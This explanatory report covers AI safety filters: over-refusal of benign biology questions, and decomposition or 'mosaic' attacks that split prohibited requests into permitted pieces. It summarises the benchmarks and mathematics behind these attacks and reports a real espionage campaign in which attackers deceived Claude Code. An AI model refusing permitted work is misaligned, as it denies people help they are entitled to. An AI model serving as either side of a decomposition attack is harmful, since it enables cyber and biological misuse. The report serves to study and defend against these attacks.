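Anthropic justified the broad filter by the harm that could result from answering a dangerous request. Its assessments indicated that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Dangerous and beneficial work also overlap in biology. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. A more precise classifier would have taken weeks or months longer, and Anthropic did not want to withhold the model from everyone else in the meantime.

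Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the safety margin in the cybersecurity classifiers also protects against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a filter. Many jailbreaks get only slightly past the filter's boundary, so if that boundary is set well inside harmless territory, they reach only more harmless material.

The argument is reasonable, particularly because most people whose questions the filter blocked still got an answer from another capable model. But it relies on Anthropic's own estimate of the danger, which users can't check. The fallback also didn't help everyone. In the exam-question test, run through Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, a block produced an error message instead of an answer, which can halt a larger automated job.

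Refusing a student's question about giraffes is an over-refusal, since Anthropic regards such questions as benign. But when a professional virologist cannot use Fable 5 for research, the block is usually intentional, because Anthropic restricts dual-use biology in this model. A more accurate classifier would help the student but not the virologist, who needs a different policy or access through a programme for verified researchers.

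### What the revisions changed

Anthropic revised the biology classifier in August 2026. It rewrote the rules for what to block, describing benign uses in more detail, and asked internal and external experts for comments. It then produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. The releases of Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November also reduced the number of blocks.

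| Change | Reduction that Anthropic reports | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Biology revision, August | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Fable 5 before the revision |
| Fable 5.1, September | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session | Earlier Fable 5 safeguards |
| Fable 5.2, November | About 55% fewer blocks overall, 60% fewer in cybersecurity, 40% fewer in biology | Fable 5.1 |

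The November figures come from early testing by Anthropic, as reported in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Multiplying the two reductions in biology would leave about 9% of the original blocks (0.15 × 0.60), but the figures may not cover the same mix of requests. In August, Anthropic gave the 85% reduction for all biology-related fallbacks in its testing. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gave it for benign requests about elementary biology and medicine, a narrower claim.

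A filter can block fewer requests without becoming more accurate. Part of the September improvement in cybersecurity came from a policy change that let Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities, which allowed requests the filter had correctly blocked before. Improvements can also be reversed. In June, after researchers at Amazon found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stopped the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more benign requests during routine programming.

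The figures in the table are all relative, so they don't show what share of benign biology questions Fable still blocks. Anthropic says the 5.2 safeguards are as robust as before, but the same coverage of the announcement gives no rate of missed harm. According to the company's help page for Fable 5 and 5.1, biology was among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September. To discourage coordinated attacks, Anthropic charges for biology requests that the classifier blocks before any answer appears, so users pay for false alarms in that category.

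Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs organisations that do this work to apply for Mythos, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions.

### Did the topic cause the refusal, or the combination?

Whether splitting helps depends on what triggered the filter. If the topic alone triggers it, every question about that topic is refused, however narrow. The giraffe question, for example, could not have been split into anything more innocent. Splitting can get a complete set of answers only if the filter passes every part (F(qᵢ) = 0 for all i), and when Fable 5 launched, that condition failed for most of biology.

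Suppose a filter blocks each part of a task with probability b, independently of the others. A task with three parts then gets 3(1 − b) answers on average, and all three with probability (1 − b)³. The exam-question test gives some values to try:

- If the parts resemble the high-school biology questions at launch, b is close to 1 and splitting gets nothing.
- If they resemble the college medicine questions, b is 8/15. The user gets 1.4 answers on average and all three about 10% of the time.
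- If the August revision reduced blocks on school biology by 85% across the board, b fell to about 0.15. The user would get all three answers about 61% of the time.

Real results would not be independent, but the example shows how much a company can change the value of splitting by retraining its classifier, even though the user does the same thing.

Splitting a request may work when the combination triggers a refusal but none of its parts would alone. It may also get an answer to the harmless part of a mixed request. In the competition, the models refused many requests about hardening but none about logs. A student whose message about both was refused could probably have got help with the logs by asking about them separately, though the hardening question might have been refused again.

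A user often can't tell from a single refusal which kind it was. The researcher whose overnight job stopped asked OpenAI's agent to show whatever part of the answer was allowed, and received the same warning. The topic alone may have triggered the filter, or the filter may have reacted to the earlier material, which was still in the conversation. Asking a narrower question in the same chat doesn't show which explanation is right.

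### The experiment that would measure splitting

None of these studies directly tested splitting by taking permitted tasks that a service refuses as a whole, dividing them into parts and counting how many parts the service answers. Campbell and colleagues reworded some requests but did not divide any. XSTest and OR-Bench, like the exam questions put to Fable 5, consist mostly of short single prompts that leave little to divide. OpenAI advises trying a narrower request but gives no success rate. There is good evidence that services refuse legitimate requests, and a plausible reason splitting could help, but these measurements don't show how often it does.

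Such an experiment would also need to resend the original task unchanged. Suppose a filter blocks each borderline task on 60% of attempts. Of the tasks it blocked once, 40% would pass unchanged on the next attempt, and without the repeat, researchers would credit splitting with that success. They would also need to send the parts both in the original conversation and in new ones, because the earlier text can cause a block.

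Counting answers also misses whether they fit together. The administrator needs a list of warning signs that matches the notice she sends out, and three answers written separately may be inconsistent. With a service like Fable, she may not need to split the request, since the fallback model may answer all of it. Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, suggest that using the fallback may lower performance only slightly. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its safeguards on and Opus 4.8 completing the tasks they blocked, while the same underlying model scored 60.9% as Mythos 5.1. A fair comparison would therefore compare the assembled answers from the stronger model with a single complete answer from the weaker one.

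## How can permitted answers add up to prohibited content?

When the administrator splits her request, she has to combine the answers herself. The fraudster has to do the same, and the policy prohibits the result he assembles. Computer security researchers were working on this problem in databases by the 1980s.

### Secrets in databases

A military database gives each record a secrecy level and shows users only the records their clearance covers. *NCSC Technical Report 005*, a review by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US National Computer Security Center, describes two ways secrets can still leak. The aggregation problem arises when a collection of records is more sensitive than any single record in it. The inference problem arises when users deduce secret information from records they are allowed to see.

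The traditional example of aggregation is an intelligence agency's telephone book. Each entry is unclassified, but the whole book is classified, perhaps because it reveals the agency's size or the staffing of each department. Similarly, an attacker learns little from a report of one broken circuit, but may learn from a list of all the broken circuits that the network currently depends on a single connection.

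Sometimes the secret is a link between two kinds of data. An employee's name and a salary figure may each be harmless, while the fact that they belong together is confidential. Database designers can protect such a link by giving it its own secrecy label. Ashby and colleagues knew of no equally effective method for the telephone book. The problem is probably even harder for an AI service, because it has no fixed set of records to label.

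In these examples, the leak comes from the information itself rather than a break-in, and agencies tolerate the risk because people need the individual records for their work. Some researchers considered policies like the one for the telephone book fundamentally unsound. Ashby and colleagues ask whether that policy is supposed to protect the total number of staff, the size of each department, or the names of particular employees. Without an answer, nobody can say how many entries are too many. An AI service has the same difficulty with P(S), because its operators can't decide which combinations to block until they have specified the result they want to withhold.

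A database also cannot control what people do with the records afterwards. Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo point out that aggregation can happen outside the database, when people talk to each other. The slides mention keeping a history of each user's queries as a defence, but describe it as resource-intensive and ineffective against users who collude.

### Mosaic prompts

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) applied this reasoning to language models in *LLM Censorship*. They write a prohibited text w as

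w = R(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

where e₁ to eₙ are pieces that the filter permits and R is the structure, meaning the knowledge of how the pieces fit together. In a mosaic prompt attack, the user asks for each piece in a separate chat and applies R himself.

As with the fraudster's three unconnected chats, the filter never receives w, and R may exist only in the user's head. The attack can therefore work even if the filter judges every piece correctly. In *Position*, a revised version of the paper, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) add that the user can spread the pieces over several accounts or public models, which makes it even harder for anyone to see the whole.

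The paper concludes that defending against mosaic prompts is "in most cases futile", because any complex text can be broken into permitted pieces. At the extreme, the pieces are single letters, which every useful model must be allowed to write. The paper concedes that this case is harmless. Someone who can arrange letters into a prohibited text must already know the text, so they learn nothing from the model. Even though a prohibited text can always be divided, then, dividing it doesn't necessarily help anyone.

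The paper also describes a worst case in which the filter permits only two answers. If the model follows an instruction to use one for 0 and the other for 1, enough answers could convey any text. This case is less relevant to ordinary decomposition, because the model has to work out the prohibited text before encoding it. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it also depends on the input filter allowing the encoding instructions.

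### Measuring what the asker learns

The letters example shows that the theory needs a measure of how much the answers contribute. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) propose one in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*. They define an inferential adversary as someone who tries to infer prohibited knowledge from a model's answers, and measure success by how much the adversary's beliefs improve. In their tests, the adversary is a small AI model that asks a larger, protected model narrower questions, extracts the relevant facts from the replies and uses them to answer the prohibited question.

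They call the measure impermissible information leakage, or IIL. For a question with one correct answer, it is

IIL = p(a\*|h, q) × log₂ [ p(a\*|h, q) / p(a\*|q) ]

The symbols mean the following:

- q is the prohibited question, and a\* is its correct answer.
- h is everything the adversary has collected, that is, his narrower questions and the answers to them.
- p(a\*|q) is the probability he gave to the correct answer before he asked anything.
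- p(a\*|h, q) is the probability he gives it afterwards.
- log₂ turns the ratio of the two into bits, with one bit for each doubling.

The logarithm alone is the same for some very different cases. It is 3.17 bits for an adversary whose confidence in the correct answer rises from 10% to 90%, and also for one whose confidence rises from 0.1% to 0.9%, because both have become nine times as confident. But the second adversary still has almost no idea of the answer. Multiplying the logarithm by the final probability gives 2.85 bits for the first adversary and 0.03 bits for the second.

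The result also depends on what the asker already knows. Someone who already gave the correct answer a probability of 50% can gain at most one bit, while someone who started at one in a thousand can gain almost ten. IIL therefore quantifies uplift, but it doesn't measure how much damage the knowledge could do, so one bit about a bicycle lock counts as much as one bit about a weapon.

### A four-digit code, one digit at a time

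Suppose a service refuses to reveal a four-digit code but will answer a question about any one digit. Before the first question, 10,000 codes are equally likely. The remaining uncertainty is log₂ N bits, where N is the number of codes still possible.

| Digits learned | Codes still possible | Remaining uncertainty | Chance of guessing the code | IIL so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 13.29 bits | 0.01% | 0 bits |
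| 1 | 1,000 | 9.97 bits | 0.1% | 0.003 bits |
| 2 | 100 | 6.64 bits | 1% | 0.07 bits |
| 3 | 10 | 3.32 bits | 10% | 1.00 bit |
| 4 | 1 | 0 bits | 100% | 13.29 bits |

Every answer removes the same amount of uncertainty, 3.32 bits. IIL hardly rises at first, then jumps with the fourth answer, which accounts for about 12.3 of the 13.3 bits. The service can't identify the fourth question as dangerous from its content alone, because it asks for another digit like the rest, and any of the four could have come last. A filter without access to the earlier answers would estimate the fourth answer's leakage at 0.003 bits, the same as for the first.

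The danger begins before the fourth digit, because someone with three digits can try all ten remaining codes unless the lock limits the number of attempts.

### A limit on leakage, and what it costs

If a filter can't see the earlier answers, it could still try to limit how much each answer leaks. Glukhov and colleagues work out what such a limit would guarantee. Let ε be the most that any single answer may leak on average, and let k be the number of questions. Then

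total leakage ≤ kε + D

where D covers dependence between the answers. For the code D is zero, because once the code is fixed, each digit is fixed too. If every possible code counts as a prohibited conclusion, each answer leaks 3.32 bits on average and four answers leak 13.29, exactly four times as much.

D matters when answers depend on the same random value. Suppose one answer is a random digit r, and another is the last digit of the sum of r and a secret digit. Neither answer alone reveals anything about the secret digit, so ε is zero. Subtracting the first answer from the second, modulo 10, gives the secret digit, so D accounts for all 3.32 bits.

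The guarantee applies to an average over all the codes that the adversary considers possible, whereas the table measures what he learns about the one true code. By the table's measure, a single digit on its own leaks 0.003 bits, and the separate leaks from all four digits add up to only 0.013 bits, about a thousandth of the real total. A service that added up how much each answer alone revealed about the true secret would conclude that almost nothing had leaked.

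To show how a service could enforce the limit, Glukhov and colleagues adapt a technique from surveys, where randomness protects people who answer embarrassing questions. The service releases the model's answer with probability

t = ε / L (or 1, if ε is larger than L)

and otherwise sends back nothing. L is the most that any single answer could leak without the mechanism. The decision has to be random because a filter that fell silent only near the secret would show the adversary that he was close. Ashby and colleagues likewise list missing data among the clues from which people draw inferences.

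Suppose the service wants to leak no more than one bit about the code over four questions, and no answer can reveal more than one digit. Then ε is 0.25 bits, L is 3.32 bits, and the service releases about 7.5% of the answers. If the adversary may ask a hundred questions, ε must fall to 0.01 bits and the service can release only 0.3% of the answers. Glukhov and colleagues prove that wherever the service uses this mechanism, the expected usefulness of an answer falls to the fraction t of what it was, so honest users lose just as much. A chatbot that left 92.5% of questions unanswered would have few users, so the example is better read as a calculation of how much usefulness is lost than as a product proposal.

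Random silence is a crude defence, but they also derive a limit for every defence that keeps each answer within ε. The information that an honest user gets from an answer is at most

ε + H + I

H is how uncertain the honest user would still be about her own question if she already knew the answer to the prohibited one. I is what the adversary learns from the answer about permitted conclusions. The limit has to hold for every prohibited question, so the one closest to her own matters most. For a question about algebra, H is large because knowing a secret about weapons would not answer it, and the limit has little effect. But the administrator and the fraudster both want to know what makes a deceptive notice convincing, so H is close to zero. Unless the answer also teaches something permitted, the service can tell the administrator little more than it would tell the fraudster.

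The mathematics is sound, but a service could not apply it directly. The service would need to know what each possible adversary believes beforehand and the most that any question could reveal. Both are easy to calculate for a four-digit code, because every possible code can be listed, but nobody has such a list for knowledge about biology or computer security.

### How this differs from a jailbreak

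A jailbreak succeeds only if the model writes text that the policy prohibits, so an output classifier has a chance to catch it. Glukhov and colleagues call someone who attempts a jailbreak a security adversary and score the attempt 1 if the answer belongs to the set of prohibited outputs and 0 if it does not. Even jailbreaks that take many messages have to end with prohibited text. Some escalate slowly from harmless questions, and others break up alarming words so that the input filter won't recognise them.

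In a decomposition attack, the output classifier can check every answer and find nothing to block. Training the model to resist tricks doesn't help either, because nobody has tricked it. The usual safety tests can also miss the problem because they measure attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a prohibited output. A model could score zero even if its answers added up to something prohibited.

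Glukhov and colleagues' further claim that robustness against jailbreaks "provides a false sense of safety" seems too strong. With a successful jailbreak, even someone who could never have planned the questions or combined the answers gets the finished result. Preventing jailbreaks stops such a person and makes everyone else do more work. In the published version of *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) themselves describe direct attacks as easy at present, and expect decomposition to matter more as defences against direct attacks improve.

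### What has to be true for decomposition to work

Splitting a refused request can work only if the filter passes each part. It is unnecessary if one part is enough, but the service could catch an answer containing the whole prohibited result by checking that answer alone.

The permitted answers, combined with what the asker already knows, must also be enough to produce the prohibited content. Ashby and colleagues object that some database researchers considered only inferences from data inside the database, when a real adversary also uses specialist knowledge, common knowledge and common sense. In one of their examples, a list of all the units in an army reveals the army's fighting strength only to a reader who knows what each type of unit can do. That information is unclassified and available elsewhere, so leaving it out of the list does not keep the army's strength secret.

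Finally, the asker must be able to plan the division and assemble the answers. Suppose he learns that the code has four different digits, and which ones, but not their order. There are 24 ways to arrange them, so he still lacks log₂ 24, or 4.58, of the original 13.29 bits, about a third. He can open the lock if he can try all 24 codes, but he will probably fail if it shuts after three attempts. To plan the division, he also has to know that the code has four digits and that the service will answer questions about them one at a time.

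### Does assembly take the same expertise that the filter protects?

One objection is that anyone who can divide a dangerous task into the right questions and combine the answers correctly must already be an expert. Such a person would gain little from the model, and the people the filter is meant to stop couldn't carry out the attack.

The objection holds when most of the difficulty lies in R, the structure. The single letters are the extreme case, and building an aeroplane is a more realistic one. Someone with correct answers to a hundred questions about wings, engines and controls still can't build one, because the parts have to suit each other. He also has to notice when an answer is wrong or when two answers rest on incompatible assumptions. Separate chats make this worse, because the model writes each answer without knowing about the others.

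Permitted answers can add up to prohibited content when the structure is common knowledge and the difficulty lies in the parts. Everyone knows that a phishing campaign consists of a message and a way to see who fell for it. A fraudster who writes poorly in his victims' language needs help writing the message but no expertise to use it.

Glukhov and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a user could in practice also learn the structure from the model he is questioning. An overview of how a kind of project is organised is often textbook material, so there is good reason for a filter to allow it.

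Another AI model can also plan the questions and combine the answers. In the tests for *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did this using answers from a protected model with 70 billion. Glukhov and colleagues also cite work by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, in which a weaker model without effective safeguards gets a stronger one to do the difficult, harmless-looking parts of a task and then makes small changes itself. So the asker doesn't need the expertise to assemble the answers, and assembly can require less expertise than the parts do. However, the tests by Glukhov and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, where assembling the answers means picking one option from a short list, so they are weak evidence that a small model could manage a long project, particularly one that involves physical work.

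The objection is therefore right about some tasks and some people. An expert can combine the answers but gains little from them, while a complete beginner could gain a lot but may not know what to ask. The people who benefit most are probably those who understand how a task fits together but can't do one or two of its parts. Cheap helper models are likely to make that group larger.

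## How much does splitting a request help someone seeking prohibited content?

Splitting a refused request helps an attacker only if they couldn't have gotten the same result more easily some other way. To measure the gain, researchers have to compare splitting with an alternative, such as asking the refused question outright, using a weaker model that refuses nothing, or searching the web. The measured gain depends heavily on which alternative they choose and what they count as success.

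### A strong model that refuses and a weak one that doesn't

The first measurement came from *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024), which tested having a strong model do the difficult, harmless-looking part of a task and a weak model without effective safeguards do the rest. The largest test had 300 tasks, each calling for a working program with a deliberate security hole. GPT-4 judged whether each program worked and contained the hole.

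| Weak model | Alone, in one attempt | Alone, with the task split | Split, with help from Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2% | 3% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 17% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 16% | 31% |

Claude 3 Opus scored 0% by itself because it almost always refused. The jump for Llama 2 70B, which Jones and colleagues emphasise, is the largest in the table. Mixtral could already do a quarter of the tasks and gained only 6 percentage points. When tasks were split but Mistral and Mixtral had to do both parts themselves, they did worse than in a single attempt, so the gain came from the strong model's work.

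Jones and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge the outputs because having experts check all 12,000 would have cost too much. Without a model's help, some of the researchers struggled to tell whether a program was correct. GPT-4 may have overrated code that a strong model had helped write. Such a bias could explain a gain of 6 points but is unlikely to explain one of 40.

Their other tests gave similar results. On 130 tasks that called for hacking scripts, Mixtral's success rate rose from 11% to 22% with help from Opus. For explicit images in unusual settings, neither image model's success rate exceeded 2% alone, but the combination reached 30%. The researchers labelled the shuffled images themselves without knowing which method had produced each one, so this result doesn't depend on an AI judge. A test of manipulative tweets is much weaker evidence, because GPT-4 simulated the people the tweets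 were meant to manipulate.

A success in these tests is a finished piece of work, but often one that a skilled person could produce without AI. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can do the whole task unaided gains nothing from combining models, so they concentrated on automated misuse, where the attacker wants a large amount of output without doing the work by hand. Their percentages are better read as measuring labour saved than new abilities.

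### Exam questions that services refuse

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) found two faults in earlier tests. Web searches and freely downloadable models could solve most of the tasks, so a strong model had little to add. Strong models also answered many of the questions when asked directly, so nobody needed to split them. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a widely used test of hazardous knowledge. According to Brown and colleagues, newer models also answered the example tasks published by Jones and colleagues.

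They therefore built a test from multiple-choice biology questions that passed three filters. Several strong models without refusals had to agree on the answer, a safety-trained model had to refuse the question, and small models had to get it wrong in at least four of five attempts. About 1% of the candidates survived, leaving 50 questions. For a set of questions T, Brown and colleagues define the gain as

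Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

where r_attack is the share answered correctly with the strong model's help, and r_weak is the share that the weak model answers correctly by itself. The weak model was Qwen2.5-7B, which did little better than guessing. Each method could send the strong model up to twelve requests per question.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Split (improved method) |
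|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1% | 19% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 47% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 67% | 66% |
| o3 | 31% | 57% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 71% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 89% | 82% |
| o3-mini | 78% | 86% | 81% |

Splitting clearly beat the jailbreaks on GPT-5 and o3, and did about as well or worse on the other models. The GPT-5 result supports Glukhov and colleagues' expectation that splitting will matter more as defences against direct attacks improve.

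GPT-5's rise in accuracy from 1% to 51% exaggerates what the attacker gained, because the test counts a refusal as a wrong answer. Someone who has been refused can still guess and be right about a quarter of the time, so the gain over guessing is about 26 points. Some of the 51% will also be lucky guesses. If the attacker learned the answers to a share k of the questions and guessed the rest, then k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.506, so k is about 34%.

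The gain also depends on how capable the weaker model is. Brown and colleagues repeated the test with larger models that anyone can download. Qwen2.5-72B answered 68% of the questions without help, more than the small model achieved with GPT-5's help. Adding GPT-5 raised its score to 78%. Qwen3-235B scored 73% with or without GPT-5, although it gained 12 points from Gemini 2.5. Another Qwen3 model had helped to set the answer key, which may have inflated Qwen3-235B's score. Llama 3.1 405B gained 37 points from GPT-5, but mainly because it refused many questions when asked directly. Someone who could run a large downloadable model without refusals would have had little reason to split questions to get GPT-5's help.

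Splitting can also make the answers worse. The strong model was willing to answer WMDP questions directly, and it scored lower when Brown and colleagues split them. They conclude that the improvement on refused questions comes from the strong model's knowledge and not from the extra requests. They also had Qwen2.5-7B do every step, and it scored only 28% to 33%. The WMDP result weakens the earlier tests by Glukhov and colleagues, who used those questions to measure leakage. It also suggests that when an honest user splits a question the service would have answered whole, this may make the answer less accurate.

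Like the tests by Glukhov and colleagues, this one is multiple choice, so a correct answer doesn't show that the attacker could have carried out the work it describes. The answer key is based on agreement between models. The filters removed questions that small models could answer, but not questions that a person could answer with enough searching online, so some of the measured gain may be available from public sources. A smaller set of 15 cybersecurity questions produced smaller gains, partly because the models refused fewer of them in the first place.

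### Tasks that an agent has to finish

An agent is a model that can use software tools and carry out a series of actions, so a test of agents can check whether they completed a task rather than whether they knew an answer. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces such a test, DecompBench, with 253 harmful tasks set in a simulated workplace with databases, file storage and messaging. Nearly half the tasks involve tampering with records or financial crime.

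Seven agents received each task, first whole and then in an average of six parts, with the conversation cleared before each part. Changes to files and databases remained, so later parts could build on earlier ones. A task counted as completed only if it passed every check. About three quarters of the checks were fixed rules, such as looking for a particular database entry, and the rest relied at least partly on an AI judge.

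| | Whole task | Split task |
|---|---|---|
| Six agents, refused | 88–96% | 6–17% |
| Six agents, completed | 3% or less | 43–68% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused | 24% | 2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, completed | 16% | 32% |

The six agents include recent models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, so the problem persists beyond the models of 2024 and 2025. A split task counts as refused if the agent refused at least one part. If the refusals were independent and each task had six parts, an agent refused only about 1% to 3% of individual parts. Most split tasks that failed did so because the agent made mistakes, and refusals accounted for at most a third of the failures.

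Kothamasu and colleagues gave the whole tasks to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and its safety training removed. It didn't refuse any of them but couldn't complete any either, so removing refusals from a weak model was not enough. A much larger downloadable model without refusals would be a harder comparison, as it was in the biology test.

Splitting may have helped the agents by giving them a plan as well as by avoiding refusals. Qwen3-Coder-30B refused 24% of the whole tasks and completed 16%, which is about 21% of those it attempted. If splitting had only removed the refusals, its success rate should have risen to roughly 21%, but it rose to 32%. The extra gain probably came from the agent having only to carry out steps that someone else had worked out, though the refused tasks may also have been easier than the others. On exam questions, splitting lowered accuracy when the model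 would have answered anyway. Long jobs with many actions seem to benefit more from splitting than questions with one answer do.

DecompBench defines success more strictly than the other studies, but Kothamasu and colleagues designed its tasks to divide into harmless-looking parts. Three guard models labelled about 97% of those parts harmless. The completion rates therefore describe tasks for which splitting is likely to work, rather than a random sample of what criminals want. The agents also began with access to the simulated company's systems. Public information can't replace that access, but an employee who has it could do some of these jobs by hand, and the comparison with a weak model doesn't measure how much time the agent would save that employee.

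### Do larger models give an attacker more?

Jones and colleagues expected the danger to grow as models improve, but their results from varying the strong model were mixed. Llama 2 70B succeeded on 43% of the programming tasks with help from Claude 3 Opus and on 39% with help from Claude 3 Haiku, a much smaller model. Each figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

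*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with 600 harmful goals. The researchers kept the questions and the method of combining the answers the same, and changed only the model that answered. Four AI judges compared the combined results in pairs, and each chose the one that gave more practical help towards the goal. A result won if at least three judges preferred it.

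Within the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, the judges tended to prefer the results from larger models, probably because those models gave better answers when they did answer. The larger models don't seem to have been more willing to answer. The largest Gemma model fully refused 5.4% of the individual questions, compared with 1.9% for the smallest, and the largest Qwen model also refused slightly more than the smallest.

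Model size mattered less when Liao and colleagues compared different model families. DeepSeek-Chat often lost, probably because it fully refused 11% of the questions, which left gaps in the combined result. GPT-5.2 fully refused 2% and partly refused another 19%. Its results were still competitive, which suggests that a partial refusal can leave an attacker with something useful.

A judge's preference is the weakest of the three measures of success, because a judge can prefer one plan even if neither would work. Liao and colleagues also left out comparisons on which fewer than three judges agreed. Every comparison was between two AI models, so the win rates don't show whether the winner was more useful than a web search. On DecompBench, by contrast, the newer and larger GPT-5.6 Sol completed fewer split tasks than GPT-5-mini, and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer than Claude Haiku 4.5, although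 Kothamasu and colleagues ran the larger models only once.

Liao and colleagues support their scaling claim with a theorem. Let R be the probability that the combined answers from a given model contain a prohibited result, and let R\* be the same probability if the answers exactly followed the patterns in the training data. For k questions with the same average excess loss,

|R − R\*| ≤ √(kΔ/2)

Here Δ is the model's excess loss, which measures how far its answers are from those patterns. (It is unrelated to the gain Δ(T) in the biology test.) As models grow, Δ usually falls, so R has to move closer to R\*. If the training data contain enough scattered information to make R\* high, a sufficiently good model will also have a high R. If R\* is close to zero, lowering Δ won't create the danger.

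The theorem is valid, but its limit is probably too loose to be informative about real models. With five questions and Δ = 0.01, R and R\* can differ by up to 16 percentage points. At Δ = 0.4, the limit reaches 100 points and excludes nothing. Since Δ covers a whole answer, an answer of 400 word-pieces would need an average excess loss below 0.001 per word-piece for the limit to exclude anything. Current models are unlikely to be that close to their training data.

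A small training experiment by Liao and colleagues has a different problem. They put supporting facts for 100 harmless how-to instructions into the training text but left out the instructions themselves. Larger models then gave the missing instructions a higher probability. But the training text also included supporting facts for the control group, another 100 instructions, so any difference between the groups can't show that the facts were responsible.

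### An espionage campaign

Anthropic reports in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that it noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. The attackers were using Claude Code to break into other organisations' computers. SecureWorld reports in *Anthropic* (2025) that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work against about 30 targets, and that Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Qasim (2025) notes in *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* that the attackers breached a small number of the targets.

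Brown and colleagues cite the campaign as a real example of decomposition because the attackers divided their intrusions into many requests that each looked plausible alone. It shows that capable attackers use the method outside the laboratory and can get real work out of a protected model with it. But the attackers also deceived Claude about what it was doing, so splitting alone doesn't explain their success. Anthropic's description of the campaign doesn't cover how they spread the requests over different accounts, and nobody can calculate a success rate without a record of failed attempts.

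The 80% to 90% figure is the share of the work the attackers handed to the AI, which is different from uplift. If the work per target stayed the same and staff time were the only limit, a team that handed over 80% of the work could attack five times as many targets, and one that handed over 90% could attack ten times as many. That would be a large gain in scale even for a group that could already do everything by hand. The gain could be smaller if people had to check the AI's work, or if the easiest 80% of the work took much less than 80% of their time.

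Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to individuals. Some of the individuals ran campaigns that Anthropic believes would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. The report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, but it chose the most notable cases, so they don't show how common such misuse is. Except in one case of copying a model's capabilities, the attackers used models other than Fable and Mythos, so the cases provide little evidence about splitting against Anthropic's strictest filters.

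### Biology research with an unknown purpose

The same report describes five cases of biology research that could have supported the development of weapons. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* gives details of several. In one, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning a study of bird flu. Claude helped with data analysis, study design and writing. Anthropic's classifiers blocked the researcher from using its more capable models, and the company estimated that the weaker ones provided only limited uplift.

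Any long research project produces thousands of narrow questions, which might look like a decomposition attack. The work could help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early or help someone create one. The questions S are on record but the context c is uncertain, so nobody can say whether answering them was a missed harm.

In another case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made a virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Such work can lead to vaccines, but the application named civilian researchers while the work was linked to a military institute. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the institute's involvement concerning but said the company does not know whether the research was meant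 for a weapon. The user had reached Claude through an intermediary platform that automatically sent refused requests to other models with looser safeguards. The user therefore didn't need to split the request, and even perfect protection against splitting in one service would not have prevented attempts elsewhere. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the platform's operator regained access under new identities.

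Anthropic also reported that users had hidden the purpose of their research, though this is weaker evidence of harmful intent than it sounds. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research* reports that the company suspected in every case that the users had ties to the government or military of a restricted country, or had concealed who and where they were. Someone in such a country has to hide their location to use Claude, even for harmless work. Anthropic says it does not claim that the researchers intended harm.

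Anthropic also chose which cases to describe. Báo Gia Lai's *Anthropic cảnh báo nguy cơ AI bị lợi dụng*, a Vietnamese newspaper article, reports that a 30-day review found about 35 separate cases of worrying research. That gives some idea of how often such cases come up, but not of how many people were trying to build a weapon or how many the review missed.

### From better answers to real harm

People disagree about how much these gains matter outside a test. Anthropic divides uplift into speed, scale and depth, and the same AI help can add very different amounts of each. An experienced espionage group may gain mainly speed and scale, while a novice would need depth, the ability to do something he couldn't do before. The biology exam comes closest to testing for depth.

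*Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports Klein's argument that the danger in biology lies in small, specialised pieces of help, since users rarely ask openly for a weapon. But *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the five cases are not evidence of "the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". The company regards them as evidence that state-linked groups doing dual-use research routinely get around its access controls.

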